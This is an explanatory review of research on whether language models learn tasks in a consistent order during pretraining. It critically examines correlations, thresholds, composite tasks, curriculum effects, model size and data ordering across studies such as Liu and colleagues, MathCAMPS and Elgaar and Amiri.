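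The tasks are short enough for a model with 1 billion parameters to learn most of them eventually. These are examples, with the number of questions in each test:

| Kind of task | Question | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK | 20 |
| Changing case | b | B | 26 |
| Coreference | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? | Alice | 20 |
| Word forms | child | children | 165 |
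| World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul | 184 |
| Translation | hello | bonjour | 173 |
| Logic | A is true and B is true. Is "A and B" true? | True | 12 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 | 20 |
| Composite: plural, then capitals | child | CHILDREN | 165 |
| Composite: translation, then reversal | hola | olleh | 178 |

Some of the other simple tasks, such as memorizing 30 pairs of words and numbers, come from a 1976 kit of cognitive tests for people. All 38 composite tasks chain operations on words, so the researchers know exactly which parts each one has. They stress that these parts describe how they built the task, and that a model may solve it another way.

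The paper's main text lists nine models: OLMo-2 at 1B, 7B and 13B, OLMo-3 7B, Amber, Crystal, and Pythia at 410M, 1.4B and 12B. The main table of correlations adds Pythia-2.8B, for a total of ten models and 45 pairs, but the appendix again uses nine models and 36 pairs. This inconsistency has little effect on the mean correlation, which is 0.81 with Pythia-2.8B and 0.82 without it.

The number of tasks also varies: it is 91 in the text but between 93 and 107 in the appendix, depending on the pair of models. The chart legends list what look like group scores for coreference, logic and multistep arithmetic beside the separate tests in those groups, so the longer list may count some skills twice. This would give those skills extra weight in the correlation.

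Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models smaller than 410M because those models performed poorly. That is reasonable in a study of order, but it means the study can't test whether every model learns the same tasks.

### From copying to multistep arithmetic

Models typically learn copying and simple coreference first, then changing the case of letters, then word forms such as plurals. Translation and other tasks that depend on knowledge come later. Multistep arithmetic, the harder reasoning tasks and many of the composite tasks come last.

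With an absolute threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlations between pairs of models range from 0.64 to 0.93. By the same conversion as before, two models would learn about 73% of task pairs in the same order at a correlation of 0.64, and about 89% at 0.93. The lowest correlation is between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia-410M, which differ greatly in size and training data.

The developer makes little difference at this threshold. The 13 pairs of models from the same developer have an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the 32 pairs from different developers. If the order depended mainly on the details of each developer's recipe, the gap should be much larger. However, developers use many of the same public text sources, so their models aren't entirely independent.

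These correlations measure only the order in which models learn tasks, not when they learn them. They also hide differences in what the models eventually learn, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place.

The ties could account for much of the agreement. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks require the model to write a word backward, and Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on these usually stayed at zero throughout training. If two models both failed on these 12 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their expected rho would still be 0.34. With these 12 shared failures, a rho of 0.81 for all 91 tasks would correspond to about 0.71 for the 79 tasks that both models learn. With 30 shared failures, it would correspond to only about 0.39 for the remaining 61.

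The paper doesn't give the number of shared failures for each pair, so we can't make this correction properly. Shared failures probably don't explain all of the correlation, because lowering the threshold to 50% should leave fewer tasks unlearned, yet the mean correlation rises to 0.86. But a lower threshold also makes more easy tasks tie at the first checkpoint, which can raise the correlation in the same way.

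### Do composite tasks come after their parts?

Composite tasks usually come no earlier than their parts, but there are many exceptions. Of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues count, 54 (71%) fit the expected order. In 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, the composite came before one of its parts, and in three strong inversions it came before both. They don't explain how they got 76 cases from 38 composites, when counting each composite once per model would give far more.

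The hypothesis therefore doesn't hold in every case, but it does better than chance. If a composite and its two parts were learned in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, but strong inversions make up only 4% of the cases.

The 71% is probably too high, though. A model that never learns to reverse words can't learn a reversal task too early, so the 12 reversal composites fit the expected order automatically. If each composite counts for two of the 76 cases, these 12 account for 24 of the 54 successes. The other composites then fit the order in 30 of 52 cases, or 58%.

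All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, and the design of the tasks may explain them. In the simple task, the model gives the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it gives the first letter of a single word after changing the word's case or translating it. The letter may be easier to find in one word than in a sentence. The model can also answer some of the translation questions without translating, because many English and French words with the same meaning start with the same letter. The simple test of capitalization uses single letters, but a model that turns "child" into "CHILDREN" has to capitalize a whole word. Some of the simple tasks that Liu and colleagues used therefore don't quite measure the skills that the composites need.

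Even if models always learned composite tasks after their parts, that wouldn't prove that they need the parts first. Composite tasks are harder than their parts, and models learn harder tasks later whether or not the tasks are related. A fairer test would compare each composite task's parts with unrelated tasks that are equally difficult. If models learned the composite task after both equally often, the order would be no evidence that it depends on its parts.

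Experiments on arithmetic give another reason for doubt. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on synthetic problems often learn the parts of a calculation in the reverse of the order people use, such as the higher-place digits of an answer before the lower-place digits. In other cases they learn several parts at once, which can then interfere with each other and cause errors that mix the parts up. Models trained on web text may learn differently, but these results show that a transformer can learn a multi-step task without learning the steps in sequence.

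### Predicting learning curves from internal vectors

To test whether tasks with similar internal vectors have similar learning curves, Liu and colleagues used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose a prompt gives the examples "run, running" and "eat, eating", followed by "sing". Just before the model answers "singing", its internal state contains information about what kind of answer to give. The function vector for forming "-ing" words is the average of this state over many such prompts, including only those that the model answers correctly. For OLMo-2 13B, Liu and colleagues used the output of selected attention heads instead of the full state.

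They then predicted the learning curve of each composite task from the curves of other tasks in the same run. The predicted accuracy at time t is a weighted sum,

predicted accuracy of C at t = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …,

where a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on are the accuracies of the other tasks. The weights come from kernel ridge regression. This method first gives each pair of tasks a similarity between 0 and 1,

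K = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2σ²),

where v and v′ are their function vectors. If two vectors are identical, K is 1, and it approaches 0 as they move apart. The weights are

w = (K_S + λI)⁻¹ k_C,

where K_S contains the similarities among the other tasks, k_C contains their similarities to the composite, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that prevents extreme weights. The actual learning curve of the composite plays no part in the calculation.

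The predictions fit the shape of the actual curves fairly well. The average R² for each model ranges from 0.68 for Crystal to 0.84 for OLMo-2 13B. One of the best fits is for OLMo-2 7B on translating French into English capitals, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 percentage points. For translating English into French capitals, R² is only 0.51. These results cover 26 composites and exclude the 12 reversal tasks because accuracy on them hardly changed.

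R² can overstate the accuracy of these predictions because Liu and colleagues calculated it as a squared correlation, which ignores the height of a curve. If a model's accuracy on a task rises steadily from 10% to 90% while the prediction rises steadily from 5% to 45%, R² is 1, but the prediction is off by 25 points on average. Most learning curves rise, so they also correlate with each other to some extent. The paper doesn't report how well the average curve of all the other tasks would predict each task, so we can't tell how much the function vectors contribute.

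When the predictions use only simple tasks, their average error across the nine models rises from 11 to 24 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that composite tasks share something their parts don't capture, which they call a composition bottleneck. For example, a model may form plurals and write capitals well but still struggle to do both in one answer. Results on other composite tasks show how large this difficulty is, but results on simple tasks don't.

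R² changes much less, from an average of 0.75 to 0.69, and rises for Pythia-410M and OLMo-2 13B. The simple tasks therefore predict the shape of the curves almost as well as the full set does, but get the height wrong. The full set also works better because it contains near-copies of the held-out task. For example, when the held-out task is translating French into uppercase English, the set still includes translating French into lowercase English and Spanish into uppercase English.

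This method can roughly reconstruct how a model learned a composite task, but it can't predict when a model will gain a skill it still lacks. It needs a function vector for the composite, and researchers can calculate one only from correct answers, so the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes. It also uses the curves of the other tasks at the same point in training.

### Why relative thresholds weaken the agreement

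The agreement between models depends strongly on the type of threshold. Liu and colleagues compared several, and their figures for individual pairs also give the averages for models from the same developer and from different developers:

| When a model counts as having learned a task | Mean rho | Range | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
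| First score above 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Above 80% at three consecutive checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| First score at half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| First score at 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The result for absolute thresholds barely changes with the level of the threshold or with the stricter three-checkpoint rule. Under relative thresholds, some pairs of models show no clear agreement. With the threshold at half of the maximum, the correlation between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B is 0.085, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.41). These two models would order about 53% of task pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

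Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak models, whose relative thresholds are low because their best scores are poor. Every model reaches half of its own best score by definition, so their claim that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion can't be right. A stronger model may simply meet it later, because its threshold is higher.

If weak models are the problem, a weak model and a strong one should disagree most, and two strong models should still agree well. The figures for individual pairs support only the first prediction. When the threshold changes from an absolute 50% to half of the maximum, the mean correlation between Pythia and OLMo models falls from 0.81 to 0.38. Among the three Pythia models, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.81, which is also consistent with this explanation because they may do badly on the same tasks. But among the three OLMo models with at least 7 billion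 parameters, which should all be strong, it falls from 0.89 to 0.64.

One of those three, OLMo-2 13B, had a somewhat unstable training run. With the threshold at half of the maximum, its correlations with the other models average 0.38. But the mean for the pairs without it is only 0.57, so one unusual run doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of threshold.

Tasks that even strong models fail may be a better explanation. Suppose a model gets one of 178 reversal questions right by luck at one checkpoint and none at any other. Its best score is 0.6% and the relative threshold is 0.3%, so the model counts as having learned reversal at that checkpoint. Another model's lucky answer may come much earlier or later. A relative threshold therefore scatters these tasks through the ranking, while an absolute threshold puts them together in last place for both models, which makes the models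 look more alike.

The length of the runs could also contribute. Liu and colleagues used up to 1 trillion tokens of each run, but the Pythia runs end at 300 billion. Once a model passes an absolute threshold, further training can't change its acquisition time. A relative threshold rises whenever the model sets a new best score. For example, if the threshold is half the best score, a model that scores at most 40% in its first 300 billion tokens has a threshold of 20%. If it later reaches 80%, the threshold rises to 40% and the acquisition time moves to a later checkpoint. The OLMo models had over three times as much training in which this could happen.

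Two further calculations would help separate these explanations. Researchers could compare relative thresholds using only tasks that both models eventually do well, and could cut off every run at 300 billion tokens. If the models still disagreed, that would mean they reach a useful level of skill in a similar order but improve along different paths.

The results so far fit the idea that models share an order of difficulty more than an order of learning. Liu and colleagues prefer to say that models share the order in which computations become feasible. A computation might become feasible when a particular circuit forms in the network, but they didn't look for such circuits at successive checkpoints. A simple test would be to compare the ranking of tasks by one model's final scores with another model's acquisition order. If these agreed about as well as two models' acquisition orders do, the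 checkpoints would add little information beyond the final scores.

### Few checkpoints and short tests

Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but about 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 50 billion tokens apart in a run of 1 trillion tokens, and about 15 billion apart in the shorter Pythia runs. Even the 15-billion-token spacing is too wide to separate the earliest skills. Induction heads, which help models copy text, form in Pythia before the first of these checkpoints. Many of the easy tasks may therefore tie in the measured order.

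Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide fluctuations in a skill. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports that models frequently and suddenly switch between matching shallow patterns and generalizing properly during pretraining, and that progress looks smooth only when few checkpoints are sampled. If the skills in this study fluctuate in the same way, their measured acquisition times depend partly on which checkpoints the researchers tested.

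Some of the most interesting tasks have the shortest tests. Basic arithmetic has ten questions and three of the six logic tests have 12, while translation has over 170. Liu and colleagues say that their absolute thresholds are above chance for every task, but some of the logic questions have only two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50% on them. On 12 such questions, a model that guesses has a 39% chance of scoring above 50% at any one checkpoint. Its chance of scoring above 80% is only 2% per checkpoint, but the chance of doing so at least once in 20 checkpoints is about 32% if the guesses are independent. The places of these short logic tests in the order are therefore much less certain than that of translation. Requiring three consecutive scores above 80% nearly eliminates this problem, so the mean of 0.79 under that rule is reassuring.

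The study doesn't include a second run with a different seed for any of the ten models, so the highest correlation one could expect is unknown. The differences between developers would matter if two runs of the same recipe correlated at 0.95, but hardly at all if they correlated at only 0.82. The 48 small models that Evanson and colleagues trained had an average correlation of 0.743 on grammar tests with a relative threshold, but the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison.

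No replication seems to have appeared since April 2026. The code and tasks are public, and a first step that needs fairly little compute would be to run the same tests on the 410M PolyPythias runs that trained normally. This would show how similar the learning order is when only the seed differs, though only for a small model that fails many of the harder tasks.

### The order of the school curriculum

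Researchers have also studied whether models learn mathematics in the order that schools teach it. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,900 problems based on the Common Core, a curriculum that 41 US states use. The problems cover 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade, such as adding within 20 or solving a pair of linear equations. Each skill has about 110 problems on average, far more than in the arithmetic tests of Liu and colleagues.

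A program generates each problem in symbols and calculates the answer. GPT-4 then turns the symbols into a short story. To check the story, GPT-4 translates it back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers discard the problem if the answer has changed. In a manual check of the problems that passed, 97.7% were faithful to the original. Because the problems are new, models are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

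The researchers tested checkpoints of Pythia-12B. After 28,000 steps, the model did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill. By step 57,000, it scored 37% on that skill and did about as well on two first-grade skills involving word problems with small numbers. About halfway through training, it began to evaluate expressions with exponents, a sixth-grade skill.

Pythia-12B learned the sixth-grade skill, working out simple exponents, much earlier than the curriculum would suggest. It finished with at least 30% accuracy on only seven of the 44 skills, and at most three of those come from second to fifth grade, so it was still failing at most of the arithmetic that children learn first. Seven skills with such low scores are too few to establish an order. The early scores may not measure mathematical ability, because at first the model often repeated the question instead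 of answering it. It had begun to give answers by step 57,000.

Mishra, Poesia and Goodman extended this work in *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2025), using checkpoints of several models, including OLMo. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an article from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the main result as a correlation between the order in which models learn the skills and the order in which schools teach them. The models learn simple arithmetic first and algebra later. The order of the training text can't explain this, because most of it was shuffled. The article doesn't report how strong the correlation is, and the researchers tested only a subset of the available OLMo checkpoints.

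Some correlation with the curriculum is almost inevitable, because schools teach easy mathematics before hard mathematics. The finished models in *MathCAMPS*, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had an average accuracy of 91% on first-grade problems, 59% on fifth-grade problems and 38% on eighth-grade problems. Across the nine grades, the rank correlation between grade and average accuracy is about −0.88. A model that learned tasks strictly in order of difficulty would therefore roughly follow the curriculum, with exceptions such as sixth grade, where the average was 78%. Comparing the order of skills within one grade would be a more demanding test.

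Models differ widely at that level. Mishra and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 had almost the same overall accuracy, 62% and 63%. But Gemma 7B scored 94% on multi-digit arithmetic and 19% on comparing two fractions, while phi-2 scored 22% and 90%. Both are fourth-grade skills. Unless one of the models learned a skill and then lost it, they must have learned these two in opposite orders at any absolute threshold between 22% and 90%. Such reversals may be common, because in 77% of model pairs, each model was better than the other on at least one skill.

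The criterion matters for mathematics too. Mishra and colleagues asked follow-up questions that changed a number in the problem or added a step, and counted a problem as solved only if the model also answered these correctly. On adding and subtracting within 1,000, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2B from 93% to 26%. By the usual threshold of 80%, the model has learned this third-grade skill only if the follow-up questions are left out.

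## What changes the order more, model size or training data?

If a skill counts as learned at 80% accuracy, a large difference in model size changes the order more than a change of developer does. At 50% accuracy, the two matter about equally. Changing only the training data can speed up some skills and leave others unlearned in small models, but the experiments that show this use too few tasks and repeated runs to measure how much the data changes the order.

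### Sorting the pairs by size and developer

Liu and colleagues studied models of different sizes from different developers, so the pairwise correlations allow a first comparison of the two factors. At the 80% threshold, OLMo-2 7B has a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo-3 7B and 0.92 with Crystal, a same-sized model from another developer. OLMo-2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B, but only 0.72 with OLMo-2 13B, which is from its own family.

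Averages over all the pairs show the same pattern. The table below divides nine of the models into a small group (Pythia-410M, OLMo-2 1B and Pythia-1.4B) and a large group (the six models from 7B to 13B). It leaves out Pythia-2.8B because correlations for that model were published at only one threshold. The last two columns show how much the correlation falls on average when the two models differ in size group and when they differ in developer, with the other factor held constant.

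| Criterion | Similar size, same developer | Similar size, different developers | Different size, same developer | Different size, different developers | Fall due to size | Fall due to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% accuracy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 80% at three consecutive checkpoints | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
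| Half of the model's best score | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

At an accuracy threshold of 80%, a difference in size lowers the correlation between two models' acquisition orders about four times as much as a difference in developer. At 50%, size no longer has the larger effect. The correlation between OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B rises from 0.72 to 0.83, and the correlation between OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B rises from 0.75 to 0.93. The 0.93 is slightly higher than the 0.91 between OLMo-2 1B and Pythia-1.4B, which are close in size.

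The developer matters most when the criterion is half of a model's own best score, but this may be because the Pythia runs are much shorter than the others. Without the Pythia models, most of the difference disappears, and pairs of similar size have an average correlation of 0.60 when they share a developer and 0.55 when they don't. When the criterion is 80% accuracy, the effect of size remains without the Pythia models. The five remaining large models have an average correlation of 0.89 with each other and 0.78 with OLMo-2 1B.

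These averages come from only nine models, three of them small, so one unusual run can shift them noticeably. A model's developer is also only a rough proxy for its training data.

### Skills that small models never learn

Small and large models probably disagree because the small models never learn some skills, rather than because they learn the same skills in different orders. Pairs of similar size average 0.88 at both thresholds, while pairs of different size average 0.84 at 50% accuracy and 0.75 at 80%. We would expect this drop if small models often level off between 50% and 80% on tasks that large models master. At the 80% threshold, such a task moves to last place in the small model's ranking but keeps its earlier place in the large model's.

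How much this matters depends on which tasks the small model fails. Suppose a large model learns all n tasks at different times, and a small model learns them in the same order but fails the last m. Because those m tasks tie for last place, the correlation is

ρ = √(1 − (m³ − m)/(n³ − n)).

If a small model fails the last 45 of 91 tasks in a large model's order but learns the rest in the same order, the correlation between the two orders falls only to 0.94. If it instead fails nine tasks scattered at random through the large model's order, the correlation falls to about 0.81 on average, even though the models agree on the order of the other 82. A few unexpected failures can therefore produce most of the size effect. Similar-sized models may also fail the same tasks, which would raise their correlation because those tasks would be tied in both orders.

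Pythia-12B and Amber agree with the three small models more than the other four large models do, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.67 to 0.74. Pythia-12B was trained on less than a third as much text as the other large models, so it may have failed more of the tasks that small models fail. If so, agreement depends on how much each model has learned, and size only partly determines that. Ranking only the tasks that both models in a pair learned would test this explanation without new training.

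### Loss as a clock

Models of different sizes may seem to learn at different times only because steps and tokens are poor measures of progress. A larger model usually learns more from the same amount of text. Models can instead be compared when they predict unseen text equally well. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) did this with six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data for 300 billion tokens.

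Their measure of progress was perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^loss,

where the loss is the average surprisal per token in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls as the loss falls, so either one can serve as the clock.

Xia and colleagues followed 102,350 tokens from books. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity at successive checkpoints, relative to the first checkpoint, and classified the token as improving, getting worse or no longer changing. About 60% of the tokens met the strict criteria for one of these classes. Tokens that had stopped changing in the 1.3B model after 10% of its training had also stopped changing in larger models. Most of these tokens were prepositions, punctuation and the like. Many tokens that had stopped changing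 in the 175B model were still improving in smaller ones.

Xia and colleagues plotted the average curve for each group of tokens against perplexity on a general validation set, and the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. Models of different sizes were therefore improving on similar tokens when they had the same overall perplexity, even though they reached it after different amounts of training. The researchers conclude that models of all sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order.

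The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the curves average over many tokens. Two models could learn the tokens within a group in different orders and still have the same average curve. Some overlap is also inevitable, since a model that predicts text better overall must predict many kinds of token better. Xia and colleagues didn't rank individual tokens by acquisition time, so we can't compare their result directly with the correlations between seeds or developers.

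Their task results have the same limitation. They tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, with two worked examples in each prompt. Models with the same perplexity had similar average accuracy. But scores on individual tasks fluctuated considerably, and an average over 74 tasks can't show which ones a model learned first.

On the same tasks, larger models were more accurate after a given number of tokens, but smaller models, except the 125M model, were more accurate after a given amount of computation. Whether larger models learn a skill earlier therefore depends on whether training is measured in tokens or computation.

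### Where the loss clock fails

Models with the same perplexity don't always make the same predictions. Xia and colleagues looked for text that small models find more probable than large ones do. Adding random words to ordinary text didn't work, because larger models predicted even the corrupted text better. They then generated text one token at a time from the difference between two models' predictions,

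score = P(125M model) − P(30B model),

discarding tokens with negative scores. The resulting text was grammatical but often made little sense. The 125M model kept improving on it throughout training, while the larger models improved at first and then got worse. On this text, models with the same overall perplexity gave different predictions.

Another exception was a set of tokens that the 1.3B model kept getting worse at predicting after the first 10% of its training. Larger models also got worse on these tokens but later improved, and their curves overlapped when plotted against perplexity, while the 1.3B model's curve kept rising. Some of this difference may come from how the tokens were chosen, because selecting tokens that got worse in one run also picks up chance changes in that run.

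Perplexity is harder to use as a measure of training progress when comparing models from different developers, because it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text and on how closely the test text resembles the training data. Measuring loss per byte on a shared text would remove the tokenizer's effect but not the training data's. Xia and colleagues warn that their findings may apply only to models with the same data and similar training procedures.

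The timing of some internal mechanisms seems to track the number of training tokens more closely than loss. The previous-token attention heads that Trott studied, for example, formed after about the same number of tokens in all four Pythia sizes. This was a single simple mechanism, so it isn't enough to tell which measure best predicts when skills such as translation appear.

### Why small models can get worse

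Loss can also be a misleading measure of how far training has progressed, because some small models get worse late in training. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, observed this decline, known as saturation, in small Pythia models trained on randomly ordered text. It didn't appear within the first 60 billion tokens, but the models' loss had begun to rise again by 300 billion.

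One proposed cause is a limit in the last layer of the network, the output head. This layer multiplies the model's internal vector by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. If the vector has r dimensions, the scores can vary in only r independent ways, although the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. If W* is the ideal matrix, the smallest possible error for a matrix limited to r dimensions is

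minimum error = the sum of σᵢ² for all i > r,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W* in descending order. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches its input in one direction. The formula adds up the directions that a small model has to leave out.

This limit explains why a small model would stop improving, but not why it would get worse. Elgaar and Amiri therefore tracked how evenly the actual output head used its available directions. They divided each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ and calculated the singular entropy,

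H = Σ pᵢ log(r pᵢ).

This measure is zero if all r directions are equally strong and reaches log r if a single direction dominates. With random data order, it jumped late in training for models of up to 160M parameters, around when their loss rose. At 410M, there was little sign of the jump.

Saturation, in which a model's loss falls and then rises during training, complicates any comparison of skill order across sizes. The model passes the same loss twice, so its loss no longer identifies a unique point in training. The model may also lose a skill it had already learned, but a ranking by first success leaves that skill's position unchanged.

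Small size alone doesn't determine whether this happens. When Elgaar and Amiri trained the same small models on the same text in sorted order, the late jump in singular entropy did not appear.

### The same text in a different order

Amber and Crystal provide the closest comparison of training data in the study by Liu and colleagues. Both are 7-billion-parameter models from LLM360, but Crystal's data contains much more code. Their acquisition orders have a correlation of 0.91 at 50% accuracy and 0.87 at 80%. The 0.87 equals the average for similar-sized models from different developers, so sharing a developer didn't clearly make their orders more similar. Crystal's order correlates even more strongly with those of OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B (0.92 with each), which suggests that the extra code didn't give it an unusual order.

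Elgaar and Amiri controlled the data much more closely. They divided the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models from 14M to 410M parameters on the same samples, either in random order or sorted from low to high by one of three scores:

- the average age at which people learn the words
- the average frequency of the words in everyday English
- verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs

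They also trained 1B models in random order and in order of verb variation. Each full run covered 300 billion tokens.

The models went through the same broad phases with all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. At 14M, sorting by word frequency lengthened the second of the five phases, and the other two sorted orders lengthened the third.

Tests of grammar differed more. These are the final scores of the 70M models on the five BLiMP tests for which Elgaar and Amiri give full results:

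| Test | Random order | Age of learning | Word frequency | Verb variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "at least" | 75.5% | 65.6% | 43.8% | 71.5% |
| Leaving out a repeated noun | 70.1% | 70.0% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Verbs that can take an object | 67.5% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 73.9% |
| Questions about an object | 63.9% | 70.1% | 61.6% | 77.5% |
| "Only" with words such as "ever" | 60.8% | 67.2% | 26.6% | 48.8% |

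The model did best on phrases such as "at least" when the training text was in random order, and on questions about an object when the text was sorted by verb variation. The number of tests on which a model finished above 70% ranged from none when the text was sorted by word frequency to four when it was sorted by verb variation. The order of the data may therefore affect which skills a small model ends up with, as well as when it learns them.

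These differences are probably larger than usual, because Elgaar and Amiri selected tests on which the data orders had different effects. They trained models with three seeds only at 14M and 31M, so each result at 70M comes from one run. Sorting the data by word frequency lowered the score on phrases such as "at least" by 32 percentage points at 70M, but made almost no difference at 31M and raised it slightly at 410M. Some of this variation across sizes could be due to the seed.

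Sorting the text also changed when the model read each kind of text. The frequency score gave words missing from its word list a value of zero, so text with many unusual symbols and terms tended to come first. The model read much of the code from GitHub early and much of the ordinary web text late. We can't tell whether the change in grammar scores came from word difficulty or from the kind of text. Researchers could separate the two by sorting the samples within each source and keeping the mixture of sources constant.

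The direction of sorting seems to matter too. At 31M parameters, reversing the order of training text sorted by verb variation lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks for most of training. Developers also change the data mixture partway through training, as Elgaar and Amiri note for Llama 3, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. Skills that depend on the later text may therefore be learned out of their usual order.

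### Logic before language

A more drastic change is to train a model on something other than language first. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino trained a 254M model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic proofs. They generated the proofs from 247 rules, such as "if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true." The model learned to write the next step of each proof.

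The researchers then kept the main part of the network but replaced the tables that connect it to a vocabulary, because logic and English use different tokens. They trained this model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained three more models on the same text: one with no earlier training, one that had learned formal languages made of matching brackets, and one that had learned simple algorithms such as sorting.

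They tested all four models on tasks from Liu and colleagues, keeping the 17 on which at least one model trained on symbols before English reached 80% accuracy. The model that began with logic reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model trained only on English. It finished at 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for the model that began with brackets, 77.3% for the English-only model and 76.8% for the model that began with algorithms. The English-only model must have reached 80% and then fallen back, so the exact difference in tokens is uncertain.

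Timing therefore changed considerably. The order changed less clearly:

| Pair of starting points | Rank correlation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None and brackets | 0.80 | 14 |
| None and algorithms | 0.77 | 10 |
| None and logic | 0.80 | 14 |
| Brackets and algorithms | 0.77 | 11 |
| Brackets and logic | 0.56 | 15 |
| Algorithms and logic | 0.90 | 13 |

At a correlation of 0.80, two models would learn about 80% of task pairs in the same order, by the same conversion as before. This is similar to the agreement between models from different developers. But this comparison has far fewer tasks, and the number varies between pairs of models, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues left out tasks that only one of the two models learned.

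The figures are too imprecise to show which kind of early training changes the order most. With 15 tasks, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.84. The correlation of 0.90 between algorithms and logic has an interval of about 0.69 to 0.97, so the intervals for even the lowest and highest results overlap. Each model had a single full run, and some tests are so short (one has a single question and two have six each) that a lucky answer can move a task a long way in the ranking. A second ordinary run would show whether 0.80 is lower than the agreement between two seeds.

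This experiment also shows the loss clock failing. The model that began with brackets and the one that began with logic both finished with a perplexity of 11.074, but their average accuracy on the tasks differed by 7.1 percentage points. Models with different training histories can therefore predict ordinary text equally well but differ in how well they have learned particular skills.

### A small model as a guide for a large one

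If models of different sizes are weak at the same skills at corresponding stages of training, developers could use a small model to decide which data to give a large one next. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* by using a 70M Pythia model to guide the training of a 12B one.

They set a target for each of five skills and counted how much training a model needed to reach all five. A skill's score is its loss at the start divided by its current loss, so a score of 3 means that the loss has fallen to a third of its initial value. After each round, an algorithm measures how far each skill is below its target and gives more of the next round to the skills that are furthest behind. Before some smoothing and limits, the share of data for skill k is proportional to

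qₖ exp(dₖ/η),

where dₖ is the gap between target and score, qₖ is a fixed base share, and η controls how strongly the algorithm favors the largest gap. For example, if two skills have equal base shares, gaps of 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 0.5, the second skill receives about 86% of the data.

Choi and colleagues recorded the sequence of data shares that the algorithm chose for the 70M model. They then trained the 12B model on an equal mixture for three rounds, found the stage of the 70M model's run that the 12B model most resembled, and followed the recorded sequence from there.

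All eight 12B runs reached their targets on five sets of simple reasoning problems from the bAbI benchmark. Together they used about 500,000 training tokens, 39.4% fewer than the 825,000 used by eight runs that always used an equal mixture. The reduction was 37.6% with the small model included. Running the algorithm directly on the 12B model gave the same 39.4% reduction. Results varied between runs, and the average reduction per run was 30.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 50.9%.

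To test whether the order itself mattered, the researchers used questions from five academic subjects in MMLU and changed one recorded sequence in several ways. All eight 12B runs reached their targets with each of these versions:

| What the 12B model received | Saving in training rounds |
|---|---|
| The full sequence in its original order | 60.3% |
| Only the most delayed skill in each round, in the original order | 25.0% |
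| The average mixture of the sequence, kept constant | 10.3% |
| The full sequence in reverse order | 6.0% |

The original order was much more useful than its reverse or its average mixture held constant. A random reordering did worse still, with two of the eight runs missing their targets. The researchers chose the original order from the small model's results before training any 12B models, but it was unusually good. When each 12B run used a sequence from a 70M run with its own seed, the average saving was 38.8%. The original order had a smaller advantage on bAbI, where it saved 35.1% and the constant mixture saved 20.1%.

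The small and large models also had trouble with the same skills. On bAbI, the two skills on which each model was furthest behind at corresponding points in training overlapped by 93%, compared with 40% expected by chance. The overlap was almost the same whether or not the runs shared a seed. Within this small set of skills, neither the seed nor a roughly 170-fold difference in size changed the order of difficulty much.

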